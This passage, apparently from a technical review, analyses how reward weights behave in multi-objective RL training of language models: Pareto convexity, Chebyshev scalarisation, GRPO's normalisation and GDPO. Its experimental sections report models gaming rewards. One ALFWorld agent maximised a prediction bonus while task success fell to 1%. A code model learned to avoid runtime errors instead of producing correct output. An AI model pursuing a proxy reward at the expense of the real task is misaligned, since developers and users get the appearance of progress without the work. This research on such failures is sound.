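The argument is general because an objective's average is linear in the probabilities of the answers. If a policy follows $\pi_A$ with probability $t$ and $\pi_B$ otherwise, then

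$$V_i\big(t\,\pi_A + (1-t)\,\pi_B\big) = t\,V_i(\pi_A) + (1-t)\,V_i(\pi_B)$$

where $V_i$ is the average reward on objective $i$. Every point on the straight line between two attainable results is therefore attainable, which is what it means for the set of results to be convex, and a convex set has no dents. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, prove that if policies may choose at random, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum with positive weights. They also show that this can fail if a policy must always act the same way in the same situation. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) adds, for a related class of problems, that with $K$ objectives a mix of at most $K$ non-random policies is always enough.

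A language model samples its answers, so it is a random policy, which these proofs allow. Lu and colleagues cite the survey to support the word "provably", but the survey concludes that the policies found by weighted sums are sufficient once random policies are allowed. Even a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt can come close to the mix by answering some prompts as A would and others as B would. A weighted sum favors short answers where they lose little accuracy and long ones where they help.

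Qiu and colleagues describe a practical difficulty that remains. No choice of weights makes a mix of A and B the single best option, because A, B and every mix of them tie at 0.50 when the weights are equal, and A or B wins outright at any other weights. A KL penalty lets the developer reach intermediate results, although a small change in the weights changes them a lot. If A and B are two answers that the starting model gives equally often, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the closed form gives A a share of 50% when the weight on accuracy is 0.5, 69% at 0.55 and 83% at 0.6.

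### One network with limited capacity

The convexity argument covers every possible distribution over answers, but a training run can reach only those that one network can represent and gradient steps can find. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) shows how too little capacity can make the front non-convex again. It studies a small linear network that predicts several quantities from the same inputs through a shared layer. If the layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, the network can achieve its best performance on all of them at once, so the front is a single point and training with any positive weights leads to it. With fewer units, the tasks compete. For three tasks and one unit, the attainable results form four curved surfaces, and a balanced optimum can lie in a valley where surfaces meet. No choice of weights leads to that optimum,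 because moving up one surface or another always raises the weighted total.

They then fitted 100,000 of these one-unit networks, each with random weights, to predict three torques in a robotics dataset. The solutions lay near the corners of the front and along parts of its edges, so most networks did well on only one or two tasks. Two methods that combine gradients reached balanced solutions in the middle of the front.

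This is evidence against fixed weights, but it has limited relevance to language models. The proofs cover linear networks whose shared layer has either a single unit or one unit fewer than there are tasks. Each task also has its own output, so the tasks conflict only over capacity. In multi-objective alignment, all the rewards score the same answer, so rewards for length and brevity would still conflict in a larger network. Extra capacity can, however, let the network represent a mix of two behaviours, which removes the dent in the front. Hu and colleagues propose the same remedy for their own networks. They choose between two networks at random for each request, which makes the front convex but requires storing both.

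Lu and colleagues argue that language models map parameters to objectives in a highly non-convex way. This can leave optimisation stuck at a poor compromise, but it doesn't make the set of results achievable with better training non-convex. An adaptive method may then outperform fixed weights because it searches better. Anyone who claims that fixed weights cannot achieve a model's results should therefore compare that model with a random mix of two fixed-weight models, as well as with each of them alone.

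### What an average hides

The coin flip beats C on average, but each answer comes from a single model. A tenant whose question goes to B has a 10% chance of a correct reply, against 45% from C. Someone who asks the same question twice may get a careful answer and then a curt, wrong one. The survey gives the example of medical treatment, where choosing a patient's therapy by tossing a coin may be inappropriate. In such settings C can be the better model, and weighted sums are defective because they never select it.

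Averages also make a mix of models look fairer than it is. Suppose one model is 10 points more accurate for native speakers than for non-native speakers, and another has the opposite gap. Choosing between them with equal probability for each question closes the measured gap, although every answer still comes from a model that is more accurate for one group. If the service makes that choice only once per user, some users always get the model that is less accurate for their group.

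An average suits some objectives better than others. It is the right measure of compute cost, because the operator pays for total tokens. For accuracy on questions where a single wrong answer does lasting harm, the share of answers that meet a minimum standard is a better measure.

### Tuned weights against elaborate optimisers

Researchers in multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks, have long argued about fixed weights. Many developed optimisers that adjust the tasks' gradients during training, because they believed conflicting gradients make a plain sum of losses inadequate. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, tested that belief by giving every task the same weight and adding the standard regularisation and stabilisation techniques from single-task training. The plain sum matched or beat the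 complex optimisers on popular supervised and reinforcement learning problems. They explain that many of the optimisers partly act as regularisation, so earlier comparisons may have credited conflict handling with gains that a simpler technique would also bring.

Hu and colleagues summarise two further studies with similar findings. In 2022, Xin and colleagues found that multi-task optimisers did not improve on a weighted sum with carefully tuned settings. In 2021, Vandenhende and colleagues found that fixed weights beat some of the specialised optimisers on tasks that require a prediction for every pixel of an image.

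Hu and colleagues presented the robot-torque experiment and the theory behind it in reply to Xin and colleagues. They say they don't aim to refute Xin and colleagues, whose experiments they consider valuable, but they object to the explanation. It relied on a proof that weighted sums can find the whole front, and that proof assumes a convex problem. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the good results of fixed weights on modern networks still have no theoretical explanation.

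These findings are compatible. The favourable experiments show that tuned weights usually perform as well as the alternatives, while the reply shows that some balanced results can be impossible to reach in principle. The experiments are the more useful guide for a developer who needs one good model, but the reply matters more to someone who wants equal performance on every objective from a small network.

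Lu and Jiang compared nine methods on language models, training for accuracy, conciseness and clarity on competition maths. One method was a weighted sum that appears to have started from equal weights. On a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the weighted sum's accuracy fell 20 percentage points from its peak as its answers shrank to about 210 tokens. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model it lost 14 points, but MGDA, one of the gradient-combining methods that had done well on the robot data, lost 42. The comparison did not test a tuned weighted sum, and Lu and Jiang were also proposing a method of their own. Still, the results suggest that equal weights are a poor default and that using a more complex method does not by itself fix the problem.

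### Fixed weights without a plain sum

Chebyshev scalarisation, which many papers spell Tchebycheff, keeps the weights fixed but looks only at the objective that is furthest behind. It chooses the policy that minimises

$$\max_{i}\; w_i\,\big(z_i - V_i(\pi)\big)$$

where $z_i$ is the best attainable result on objective $i$, or a slightly higher target. In the example with A, B and C, the best result on each objective is 0.90. With equal weights, A and B both have a largest weighted shortfall of 0.40, and C has 0.225, so C wins among the three. The coin flip does better still, at 0.20.

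The weights also give finer control than they do in a weighted sum. Suppose the policy may use A for any share of questions and B for the rest. Its shortfall on accuracy is then 0.8 times B's share, and its shortfall on brevity is 0.8 times A's share. The two weighted shortfalls are equal when A's share equals the weight on accuracy. A weight of 0.8 therefore produces a policy that uses A for 80% of questions and scores (0.74, 0.26), whereas a weighted sum would produce one that always uses A. Qiu and colleagues prefer the method for this finer control and because it can find every Pareto-optimal policy even if policies are not allowed to choose at random.

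It has costs. Two policies with the same largest shortfall tie, even if one of them is better on everything else. The survey's version breaks such ties by adding a small multiple of the sum of all the shortfalls. The maximum also has a kink wherever the worst objective changes, which makes it awkward to optimise. A smoothed version replaces it with

$$\mu \log \sum_{i} \exp\!\Big(\frac{w_i\,(z_i - V_i(\pi))}{\mu}\Big)$$

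which approaches the true maximum as $\mu$ gets smaller. Finding $z_i$ may take an extra training run per objective, unless the developer uses the top of the reward scale instead.

The result also depends on whether the developer averages before or after applying the formula. The survey shows this with two rewards, (0, 3) and (3, 0), and a target of (3, 3). Added together, the rewards meet the target exactly and score 0. Scored one at a time, they come to −3.03. For a language model, applying the formula to each answer favours answers that are each balanced, like C, while applying it to averages over many answers allows the mix of A and B. Applying it to averages also behaves like a weighted sum in which the weights that drive the updates keep moving towards the worst objective, even though the developer's weights stay fixed.

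Chebyshev scalarisation was one of nine methods that Lu and Jiang compared. On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, it reached 44% accuracy, against about 36% for the weighted sum. But its answers were three to four times as long as those from Lu and Jiang's own method, which reached 42%, so it gained much of its accuracy by using more tokens.

Multiplying the rewards is another option. Developers already do this when they give a length reward only to correct answers, since a wrong answer then scores zero however short it is. In its weighted form the product is

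$$\prod_{i} r_i(x,y)^{\,w_i}$$

so the weights become exponents. With equal weights of 0.5, the scores of A and B each give 0.30 and those of C give 0.45. A product therefore favours balance too, because raising one reward is worth little while another is close to zero.

Multiplying rewards makes the signal sparse, because an answer that scores zero on any objective gets zero overall. Suppose one answer in ten is correct, half of all answers are short enough, and the two are independent. Only 5% of answers then get a nonzero reward. A group of eight has a 34% chance of containing at least one of them, compared with 57% if only correctness counts. A group in which every answer scores zero provides no learning signal for GRPO. The rewards being multiplied also can't be negative, which rules out raw scores from many reward models.

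### Choosing weights with a small sweep

When the relative values of the objectives aren't known, the usual method is to train with several sets of weights and compare the results. Li and colleagues describe building a whole Pareto front this way, with one run for each weight vector. An even grid of weights uses many runs in regions where the results don't change. The following procedure uses fewer runs.

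1. Put every reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and measure the starting model on each. Even then GRPO's normalisation can blunt the weights, the problem that GDPO addresses.
2. Train one model per objective with nearly all the weight on that objective, for example 0.95 and 0.05. A weight of exactly zero would leave training indifferent to the other objective, even where an improvement costs nothing.
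3. Find the weights at which these models tie, and train there.
4. Repeat the third step between each pair of neighbouring results, and stop where a new run no longer improves on the tie.
5. Retrain the two best candidates with other random seeds, choose between them on validation data, and report the winner's results on separate test data.

Suppose the runs in the second step give model P, with accuracy 0.88 and brevity 0.20, and model Q, with accuracy 0.80 and brevity 0.80. The weight on accuracy at which they tie is

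$$w = \frac{0.80-0.20}{(0.88-0.80)+(0.80-0.20)} \approx 0.88$$

and both then have a weighted total of 0.80. At equal weights Q would win by 0.80 to 0.54, so a run there would probably land close to Q again. If the run at 0.88 produces accuracy of 0.86 and brevity of 0.60, its total is 0.83 and the search has found a useful compromise. If it produces 0.84 and 0.45, its total is 0.79, and sending half of the questions to P and half to Q would give the same accuracy with shorter answers. The developer should then suspect poor training, or try Chebyshev scalarisation if random mixing is unacceptable.

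With three objectives, the second step gives three models, and the tie is the set of weights at which all three have the same total. The result divides the triangle between the models into three smaller triangles. The developer can then do one more run for each, skipping any triangle for which the calculation produces a negative weight.

| Plan | Runs for two objectives | Runs for three objectives |
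|---|---|---|
| Even grid in steps of 0.25 | 5 | 15 |
| Even grid in steps of 0.1 | 11 | 66 |
| Two rounds of ties | 5 | 7 |
| Two rounds of ties, then two extra seeds for each of two candidates | 9 | 11 |

The slowest runs in the answer-length experiments by Nohara and colleagues took at least 576 GPU-hours each. At that rate, the eleven runs would take about 6,300 GPU-hours and the 66-run grid about 38,000. The extra seeds are worth running because two runs with identical settings in the brevity experiment by Lee and colleagues ended 25 percentage points apart, a larger difference than most changes in weights would produce.

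Comparing similar weight settings may reveal very little. Lu and colleagues used three fixed settings as baselines for their adaptive method. The weight on accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.5, but under GRPO all three settings averaged between 83.2% and 83.7% accuracy. Running the sweep on a smaller or older model saves compute, but the weights may not transfer. Lu and Jiang found that the same training procedure hurt accuracy on some models and improved every objective on others. If different users want different trade-offs, the developer can keep several models from the sweep. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) studies how to build a small portfolio of policies that serves many weight vectors.

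## Why the chosen weights often do not take effect

Developers weight each objective by how much it should count, but GRPO normalises the weighted totals within each group before it trains on them. An objective's influence then depends on how much its reward varies between answers to the same prompt and on how easily the model can earn it, both of which can matter more than the weights. The worked examples below calculate the standard deviation as Liu and colleagues do, dividing by $G-1$.

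### The reward that varies most dominates

Suppose two unrelated rewards have equal weights, but across the answers to a prompt one has a standard deviation of 1 and the other of 5. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove that in very large groups the correlation between a reward and GRPO's advantage is

$$\mathrm{Corr}(r_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j\neq i}\mathrm{Cov}(r_i, r_j)}{\sigma_i\,\sigma}$$

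where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of reward $i$, $\sigma$ is that of the total, and the covariance $\mathrm{Cov}$ measures how far two rewards rise and fall together. For unrelated rewards this reduces to $\sigma_i/\sigma$. In the example, $\sigma$ is $\sqrt{26}$, or about 5.1, so the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98 and the policy learns almost entirely from the second reward. Multiplying a reward by a weight multiplies its standard deviation too, so weights of 5 and 1 would restore the balance. They would stop doing so as soon as training changed the standard deviations.

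Ichihara and colleagues saw the reward that varied more dominate when they trained small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward measured accuracy against a reference translation and the other measured readability, which varied more. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, GRPO raised the readability score from 0.67 to 0.90, while the accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its outputs was a simple English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability. A separate language model used as a judge preferred the trained model's output to the starting model's only 35.6% of the time. When the researchers normalised each reward separately before adding them, that figure rose to 68.8%.

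A reward can have a large spread because it is noisy, not because it carries more information. In a simpler test, the same researchers used three rewards that favoured the same choices but contained very different amounts of random noise. GRPO learned the noisiest reward but learned the other two slowly or not at all.

### A shared factor cancels

When GRPO scores two answers on two yes/no rewards, each answer's total is 0, 1 or 2. If the totals are 0 and 1, their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.71, which gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, but the advantages are the same, so meeting both objectives earns no more credit than meeting one.

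The general rule follows from the formula for the advantage. Suppose the rewards for one prompt have the form $r_i = a + c\,s_i$, where $a$ and the positive factor $c$ are the same for every answer. Then

$$A_i = \frac{(a + c\,s_i) - (a + c\,\mathrm{mean}(s))}{c\,\mathrm{std}(s)} = \frac{s_i - \mathrm{mean}(s)}{\mathrm{std}(s)}$$

Both $a$ and $c$ cancel out. Any positive factor shared by all the answers to one prompt also cancels out, which is why extra reward for correct answers to non-native speakers had no effect in the tenancy example.

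The same rule removes an objective's weight when only that objective's reward varies. The table shows four answers to a question, with a weight of 1 on correctness and two weights on staying within a length limit.

| Group | Answer | Advantage at length weight 1 | Advantage at length weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four correct | Short (two answers) | +0.87 | +0.87 |
| All four correct | Long (two answers) | −0.87 | −0.87 |
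| Two correct | Correct and short | +1.22 | +0.95 |
| Two correct | Correct and long | 0 | +0.78 |
| Two correct | Wrong and short | 0 | −0.78 |
| Two correct | Wrong and long | −1.22 | −0.95 |

When some answers are correct and others wrong, a lower weight on brevity makes correctness matter more, as the developer intended. When all four answers are correct or all four are wrong, cutting that weight tenfold changes nothing. Training therefore still pushes the model at full strength to be brief on questions it can't yet answer.

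Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, therefore prefer to apply length penalties with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards prompts on which every answer is correct or every answer is wrong. This avoids the problem, but it also discards the questions on which the model could most safely give shorter answers.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested the rule on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. An agent earned 10 points for completing a task and a small extra reward for getting better at predicting what it would see next. All the attempts in a group often failed, which left the extra reward as the main difference between them. Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 for the extra reward. The advantages reached between 7 and 9 in all three runs, with no trend across the coefficients. They could grow so large because the software compared up to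 200 steps at a time. Every run ended with an agent that predicted its surroundings almost perfectly but had a success rate of 1% or less. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, the agent did as well as one trained without the extra reward.

Wang's proof that the coefficient cancels assumes that the extra reward varies much more within the group than anything else does, including a small penalty for invalid actions. If something else varies by a similar amount, the coefficient still has some effect.

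### Leaving out the standard deviation

The obvious way to prevent the cancellation is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues note that Dr. GRPO and DeepSeek-V3.2 both do this. Every weight then keeps its effect. For example, totals of 0 and 1 give advantages of −0.5 and +0.5, while totals of 0 and 2 give −1 and +1.

Differences in scale between the rewards remain, however. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Over five runs without dividing by the standard deviation, the model never learned the required format and scored 0% for it on BFCL-v3, a benchmark of tool use, while ordinary GRPO scored 76.3%. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable training. The cancellation may also have helped ordinary GRPO, because when all the answers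 to a prompt are equally correct, dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the small differences in format, so the model learns from them.

### Normalising each reward separately

GDPO, which Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA introduced in January 2026, normalises each reward within the group before adding them up:

$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \mathrm{mean}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}{\mathrm{std}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}$$

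Here $r_{k,i}$ is the reward that answer $i$ receives for objective $k$, and $w_k$ is that objective's weight. If every answer in the group receives the same reward for an objective, that objective contributes zero. GDPO then subtracts the average of these sums over the whole batch of prompts and divides by their standard deviation, which stops the advantages growing as developers add objectives. Some runs without this step failed to converge. Four months earlier, Ichihara and colleagues had proposed normalising each objective's rewards separately, but without the step across the batch.

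The table returns to the case of two answers and two yes/no rewards, before the step across the batch.

| Totals | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −1.41 and +1.41 |
| Equal | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

When two answers have total rewards of 0 and 2, the better answer wins on both rewards and gets 0.71 for each, so the model learns twice as much from the comparison as it would if that answer won on only one.

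GDPO's weights also take effect, because they multiply the advantages after the division. In the earlier group of four correct answers, the short ones would get +0.87 at a length weight of 1 and +0.087 at 0.1. The batch-wide step divides every prompt's advantages by the same number, so it preserves this difference relative to other prompts. If a developer instead multiplies the raw rewards by the weights before GDPO normalises them, the weights will have no effect.

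Liu and colleagues also argue for GDPO on the grounds that GRPO gives the same advantage to different combinations of rewards. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) extends this argument to continuous rewards and proves that, with the other answers held fixed, GRPO's advantage for an answer depends only on its total reward. This is not obviously a fault, because two answers with the same weighted total are equally good if the weights express what the developer wants. One of Liu and colleagues' examples is also wrong. In it, three answers score (1, 1, 0) on the first reward and (0, 0, 1) on the second, so each has a total of 1. Liu and colleagues claim that GDPO distinguishes these answers, but the two normalised rewards are exact opposites, so with equal weights they add up to zero for every answer. A better reason to use GDPO seems to be that the weights keep their effect.

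In the tool-calling experiment, GDPO raised average accuracy over five runs from GRPO's 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. With a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 39.2% to 40.9% and formatting barely changed.

### Accuracy and length in mathematics

In the main experiment, Liu and colleagues trained models for two competing goals, accuracy and brevity. They trained DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 500 steps on about 40,000 competition-level problems. The models wrote 16 answers to each problem, each up to 8,000 tokens long. An answer earned 1 point for being correct and, whether or not it was correct, 1 point for being at most 4,000 tokens long. In the tests, the models could write up to 32,000 tokens. Each cell below gives accuracy, followed by the share of answers over 4,000 tokens.

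| Model | Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | MATH | 84.3% / 35.0% | 83.6% / 1.5% | 86.2% / 0.8% |
| | AIME | 29.8% / 91.5% | 23.1% / 10.8% | 29.4% / 6.5% |
| | AMC | 62.0% / 67.5% | 64.5% / 3.2% | 69.0% / 2.3% |
| | Minerva | 38.4% / 51.4% | 43.5% / 1.7% | 44.0% / 0.3% |
| | Olympiad Bench | 44.1% / 70.1% | 44.3% / 2.6% | 46.6% / 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | MATH | 93.6% / 26.0% | 94.1% / 0.5% | 93.9% / 0.1% |
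| | AIME | 55.4% / 85.6% | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% |
| | AMC | 82.9% / 57.2% | 83.8% / 0.6% | 84.0% / 0.3% |
| | Minerva | 49.8% / 41.8% | 53.2% / 0.2% | 53.8% / 0.1% |
| | Olympiad Bench | 58.2% / 60.6% | 60.2% / 1.1% | 59.7% / 0.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | MATH | 94.6% / 11.3% | 93.9% / 0.8% | 93.9% / 0.1% |
| | AIME | 63.7% / 71.3% | 54.6% / 2.5% | 56.9% / 0.1% |
| | AMC | 84.5% / 33.9% | 85.2% / 0.7% | 84.3% / 0.1% |
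| | Minerva | 50.7% / 9.1% | 52.4% / 0.3% | 51.9% / 0.1% |
| | Olympiad Bench | 65.7% / 41.3% | 66.8% / 1.6% | 67.5% / 1.0% |

GDPO produced fewer over-long answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and equally accurate in one. The gains were clearest for the smallest model. Late in its GRPO run, after about 400 steps, correctness began to fall and the longest answers got longer, while the GDPO run kept improving.

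On AIME, the hardest of these benchmarks, both methods lowered all three models' accuracy from its level before training, GDPO by 0.4, 2.3 and 6.8 points and GRPO by 6.7, 5.2 and 9.1. Before training, the models used more than 4,000 tokens on most AIME answers, so a reward for staying under that limit was bound to lower accuracy. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a 2-point difference amounts to less than one problem. Liu and colleagues also report one result per setting here, rather than an average over several training runs.

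### Lowering the weight on length

A developer who thinks these models gave up too much accuracy would naturally lower the length weight. Liu and colleagues tried this with DeepSeek-R1-7B, keeping the correctness weight at 1. Halving the length weight from 1 to 0.5 raised the share of over-long AIME answers from 2.1% to 2.3% under GRPO and from 0.2% to 0.8% under GDPO. That share was 85.6% before training. It rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25, to 4.9% under GRPO and 3.9% under GDPO.

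Liu and colleagues attribute this to difficulty, because a model can learn to stop early much sooner than it can learn to solve harder problems. Cancellation can't be the cause, since GDPO's weights don't cancel. The size of the reward matters too. Ignoring normalisation, a long answer earns more than a short one only if the extra tokens raise the chance of being correct by more than the length weight. At a weight of 0.5 that means 50 percentage points, and few problems gain that much from a longer answer. Even at 0.25, if a model solves a problem 10% of the time with a short answer and 30% with a long one, the short answer earns more (0.35 against 0.30).

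### Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct

The length reward can instead depend on correctness:

$$\tilde{r}_{\mathrm{length}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is correct and has at most 4,000 tokens} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

On the same problem, with a length weight of 1, short answers now earn 0.20 on average and long ones 0.30, so the model earns more by thinking longer. On an easy problem that it solves 95% of the time with a short answer and 97% with a long one, short answers earn 1.90 and long ones 0.97. The reward therefore favors short answers on easy problems and longer ones on hard problems. The change also removes the pressure to shorten answers in groups where every answer is wrong, because they all earn zero.

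Liu and colleagues repeated the 7-billion-parameter runs with this conditioned reward. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on AIME, followed by the share of over-long answers.

| Length weight | GRPO, plain reward | GDPO, plain reward | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% | 53.3% / 29.2% | 57.7% / 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% / 2.5% | 54.4% / 1.5% | 55.5% / 38.3% | 56.0% / 31.9% |
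| 0.5 | 52.1% / 2.3% | 53.8% / 0.8% | 56.5% / 43.8% | 57.7% / 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% / 4.9% | 54.7% / 3.9% | 56.8% / 51.2% | 57.7% / 32.8% |

At a weight of 1, conditioning the reward raised GDPO's accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the model's 55.4% before training. The share of over-long answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the original 85.6%. No change of weight under the plain reward came close to that accuracy. Correctness also dropped much less early in training.

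Liu and colleagues say that the weights behave more predictably once the reward depends on correctness, but this held for GRPO and not for GDPO. Each cut in the weight allowed more long answers under GRPO, whereas almost all of the change under GDPO came between weights of 1 and 0.75.

These runs also suggest that GDPO reaches better trade-offs than GRPO can reach by changing the weights. Averaged over the five benchmarks, conditioned GDPO at a weight of 0.25 reached 71.2% accuracy, with 13.8% of answers over the length limit. GRPO at 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 had more over-long answers and at most 70.6% accuracy. At a weight of 1, GRPO had fewer over-long answers (10.7%) but only 68.3% accuracy, while GDPO at the same weight had 4.9% over-long answers and 70.4% accuracy.

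### Three rewards for code

Liu and colleagues then trained DeepSeek-R1-7B for 400 steps on 24,000 programming problems, using the pass-rate reward, the bug reward and a length reward that a program could earn only by passing every test. The table gives the pass rate, the share of over-long answers and the share of programs with bugs.

| Benchmark | GDPO without the bug reward | GRPO, all three rewards | GDPO, all three rewards |
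|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | 68.3% / 5.0% / 23.5% | 68.1% / 11.2% / 20.3% | 67.8% / 8.5% / 18.8% |
| CodeContests | 65.8% / 14.3% / 13.2% | 65.6% / 19.3% / 3.9% | 65.6% / 15.8% / 2.5% |
| Codeforces | 71.2% / 18.4% / 5.6% | 69.5% / 16.9% / 2.5% | 69.4% / 13.6% / 1.8% |
| Taco | 48.4% / 10.8% / 36.2% | 44.4% / 14.7% / 30.0% | 45.1% / 10.6% / 28.0% |

With all three rewards, GDPO's pass rates were within a point of GRPO's, and its answers were shorter and less buggy on every benchmark. But adding the bug reward to GDPO lowered its pass rate on all of them, by 0.2 to 3.3 points, presumably because the model learned to write programs that run without errors rather than programs that give the right output.

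This is direct evidence that GDPO can handle three rewards, but two of them measure aspects of working code. None compares groups of people.

### When an objective is nearly solved

Normalising each reward separately gives every reward that varies the same spread, however small its original differences. He, Bi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAW* that this amplifies noise once the model has almost mastered an objective. In the table, which adapts their example, the small differences in the nearly solved reward are noise, and only answer 1 has made progress on the objective the model is still learning.

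| Answer | Nearly solved reward | Reward still being learned | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 | +1.49 | +0.28 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0 | −0.30 | +0.72 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0 | −0.59 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0 | −0.59 | −0.50 |

GRPO ranks answer 1 highest, but GDPO puts answer 2 first, even though its only advantage is 0.05 of random variation. GRPO makes a similar mistake when the real progress is as small as the noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) gives a more general reason for concern about dividing by a small spread. It proves that, for a given amount of noise, the minimum error in a prompt's gradient is inversely proportional to the variance of its reward.

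Yes/no rewards from a reliable checker contain little noise, but GDPO can still exaggerate a rare failure. Suppose 8 of 16 answers to a problem are correct, and only one, which is correct, exceeds the length limit. GDPO normalises each reward separately, so that answer gets +0.97 for correctness and −3.75 for length, a total of −2.78. A short wrong answer gets a total of −0.72. GRPO would give both answers −0.85. GDPO therefore discourages the long correct answer almost four times as strongly as the short wrong one, although the developer weighted both objectives equally. The developer would want this only if exceeding the limit were worse than being wrong. The large length penalty may partly explain why GDPO left so few over-long answers in the mathematics runs.

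### Tests by other researchers

Liu and colleagues tested their own method, on models of at most 7 billion parameters. Other groups have since compared GDPO with GRPO, also on small models and usually as baselines for their own methods.

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) trained four coding models with seven weighted rewards, including ones for valid syntax, successful execution, passing every test and speed. For tool calling, He and colleagues repeated the earlier experiment and tested on a later version of the benchmark. *C-MORAL* (Gao, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to redesign drug molecules, improving some properties without worsening others. The table shows average pass rates for code, accuracy for tool calls and success rates for molecules.

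| Test | Parameters | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.5 billion | 23.8% | 26.0% | 26.0% |
| Code | 1.5 billion | 32.5% | 35.6% | 35.4% |
| Code | 3 billion | 41.9% | 43.3% | 43.4% |
| Code | 7 billion | 47.6% | 47.3% | 48.9% |
| Tool calls | 1.5 billion | 31.3% | 32.6% | 33.8% |
| Tool calls | 3 billion | 34.6% | 36.3% | 35.6% |
| Molecules | 7 billion | 33.7% | 24.2% | 9.5% |

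GDPO's advantage was much less consistent here than in the original experiments. On code, it made almost no difference except in the largest model, and on tool calls, it helped the smaller model and hurt the larger one.

The molecule result is the most serious failure, because both methods made the model worse, GDPO by far more. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the plain sum, which let the model improve the easy properties and sacrifice the rest. Success required every property to be acceptable, so a gain on one couldn't make up for a loss on another. They replaced GDPO's sum with a smooth minimum, which gives most weight to the worst objective, much as the smoothed Chebyshev formula does, and success rose to 37.3%. Scoring every property on a common scale raised it further, to 47.0%. GRPO reached 48.9% with the same scoring and a geometric mean. How the objectives were combined mattered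 far more than the choice between GRPO and GDPO.

Two further tests favour separate normalisation. Ye and colleagues, at Apple, report that it improved image captions when they trained for correctness, completeness and fluency. *Two is better than one* (2026) describes a better controlled comparison, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned from two rewards that needed no labelled answers. The runs used the same prompts and random seeds, and differed only in whether the rewards were normalised before or after they were added together. Accuracy stayed at its peak when the rewards were normalised first, but peaked early and then declined when they were added first.

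### Later variants

Hu, Jing and colleagues keep the weighted total but change what GRPO divides it by. Their denominator depends on how strongly the rewards correlate, not on the rewards' size. When only one reward varies, the denominator is 1, so the weight keeps its effect. Their method had the highest average pass rate at all four model sizes, reaching 51.5% with 7 billion parameters. A reward with a larger range still has more influence on the total, so the developer must choose the scales carefully.

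Other variants keep GDPO's separate normalisation but change the weights during training. He et al. give less weight to rewards that have become uniform, and *DVAO* (2026) bases the weights on each reward's variance. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) reduces the weight of objectives the model has mastered, and becomes GDPO when that adjustment is switched off. It also shows that normalising across the batch gives the remaining unsolved prompts larger updates as training succeeds. With a single yes/no reward, if only a quarter of the prompts have answers that differ in reward, this step doubles those prompts' advantages.

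*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) makes the more basic objection that GDPO still adds the objectives into one advantage before it updates the policy, so objectives that require opposite changes to the parameters continue to interfere with each other.

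## Adjusting the weights during training

Fixed weights keep each objective's nominal share of the update constant throughout training, but models learn some objectives much sooner than others. When Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on one objective at a time, answer length reached its best level at about step 165 and clarity did so only after step 240.

The order in which objectives improve is hard to predict. In the GDPO maths runs, brevity improved first. In a tool-calling run that He and colleagues examined, correct formatting began to improve quickly only after correctness had levelled off at 25 to 30 steps, even though formatting looks like the easier skill.

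An objective that the model has already mastered still adds noise to the updates. Suppose one answer in a group of four makes the first progress on a hard objective and scores 0.04, while the others score 0. That answer is 0.03 above the group's average. If it also scores 0.03 below average on a mastered objective, the two differences cancel under GRPO and the answer is not reinforced. Adaptive weighting is meant to prevent this by moving weight towards the objectives on which the model can still improve.

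### Scaling rewards by the gain in hypervolume

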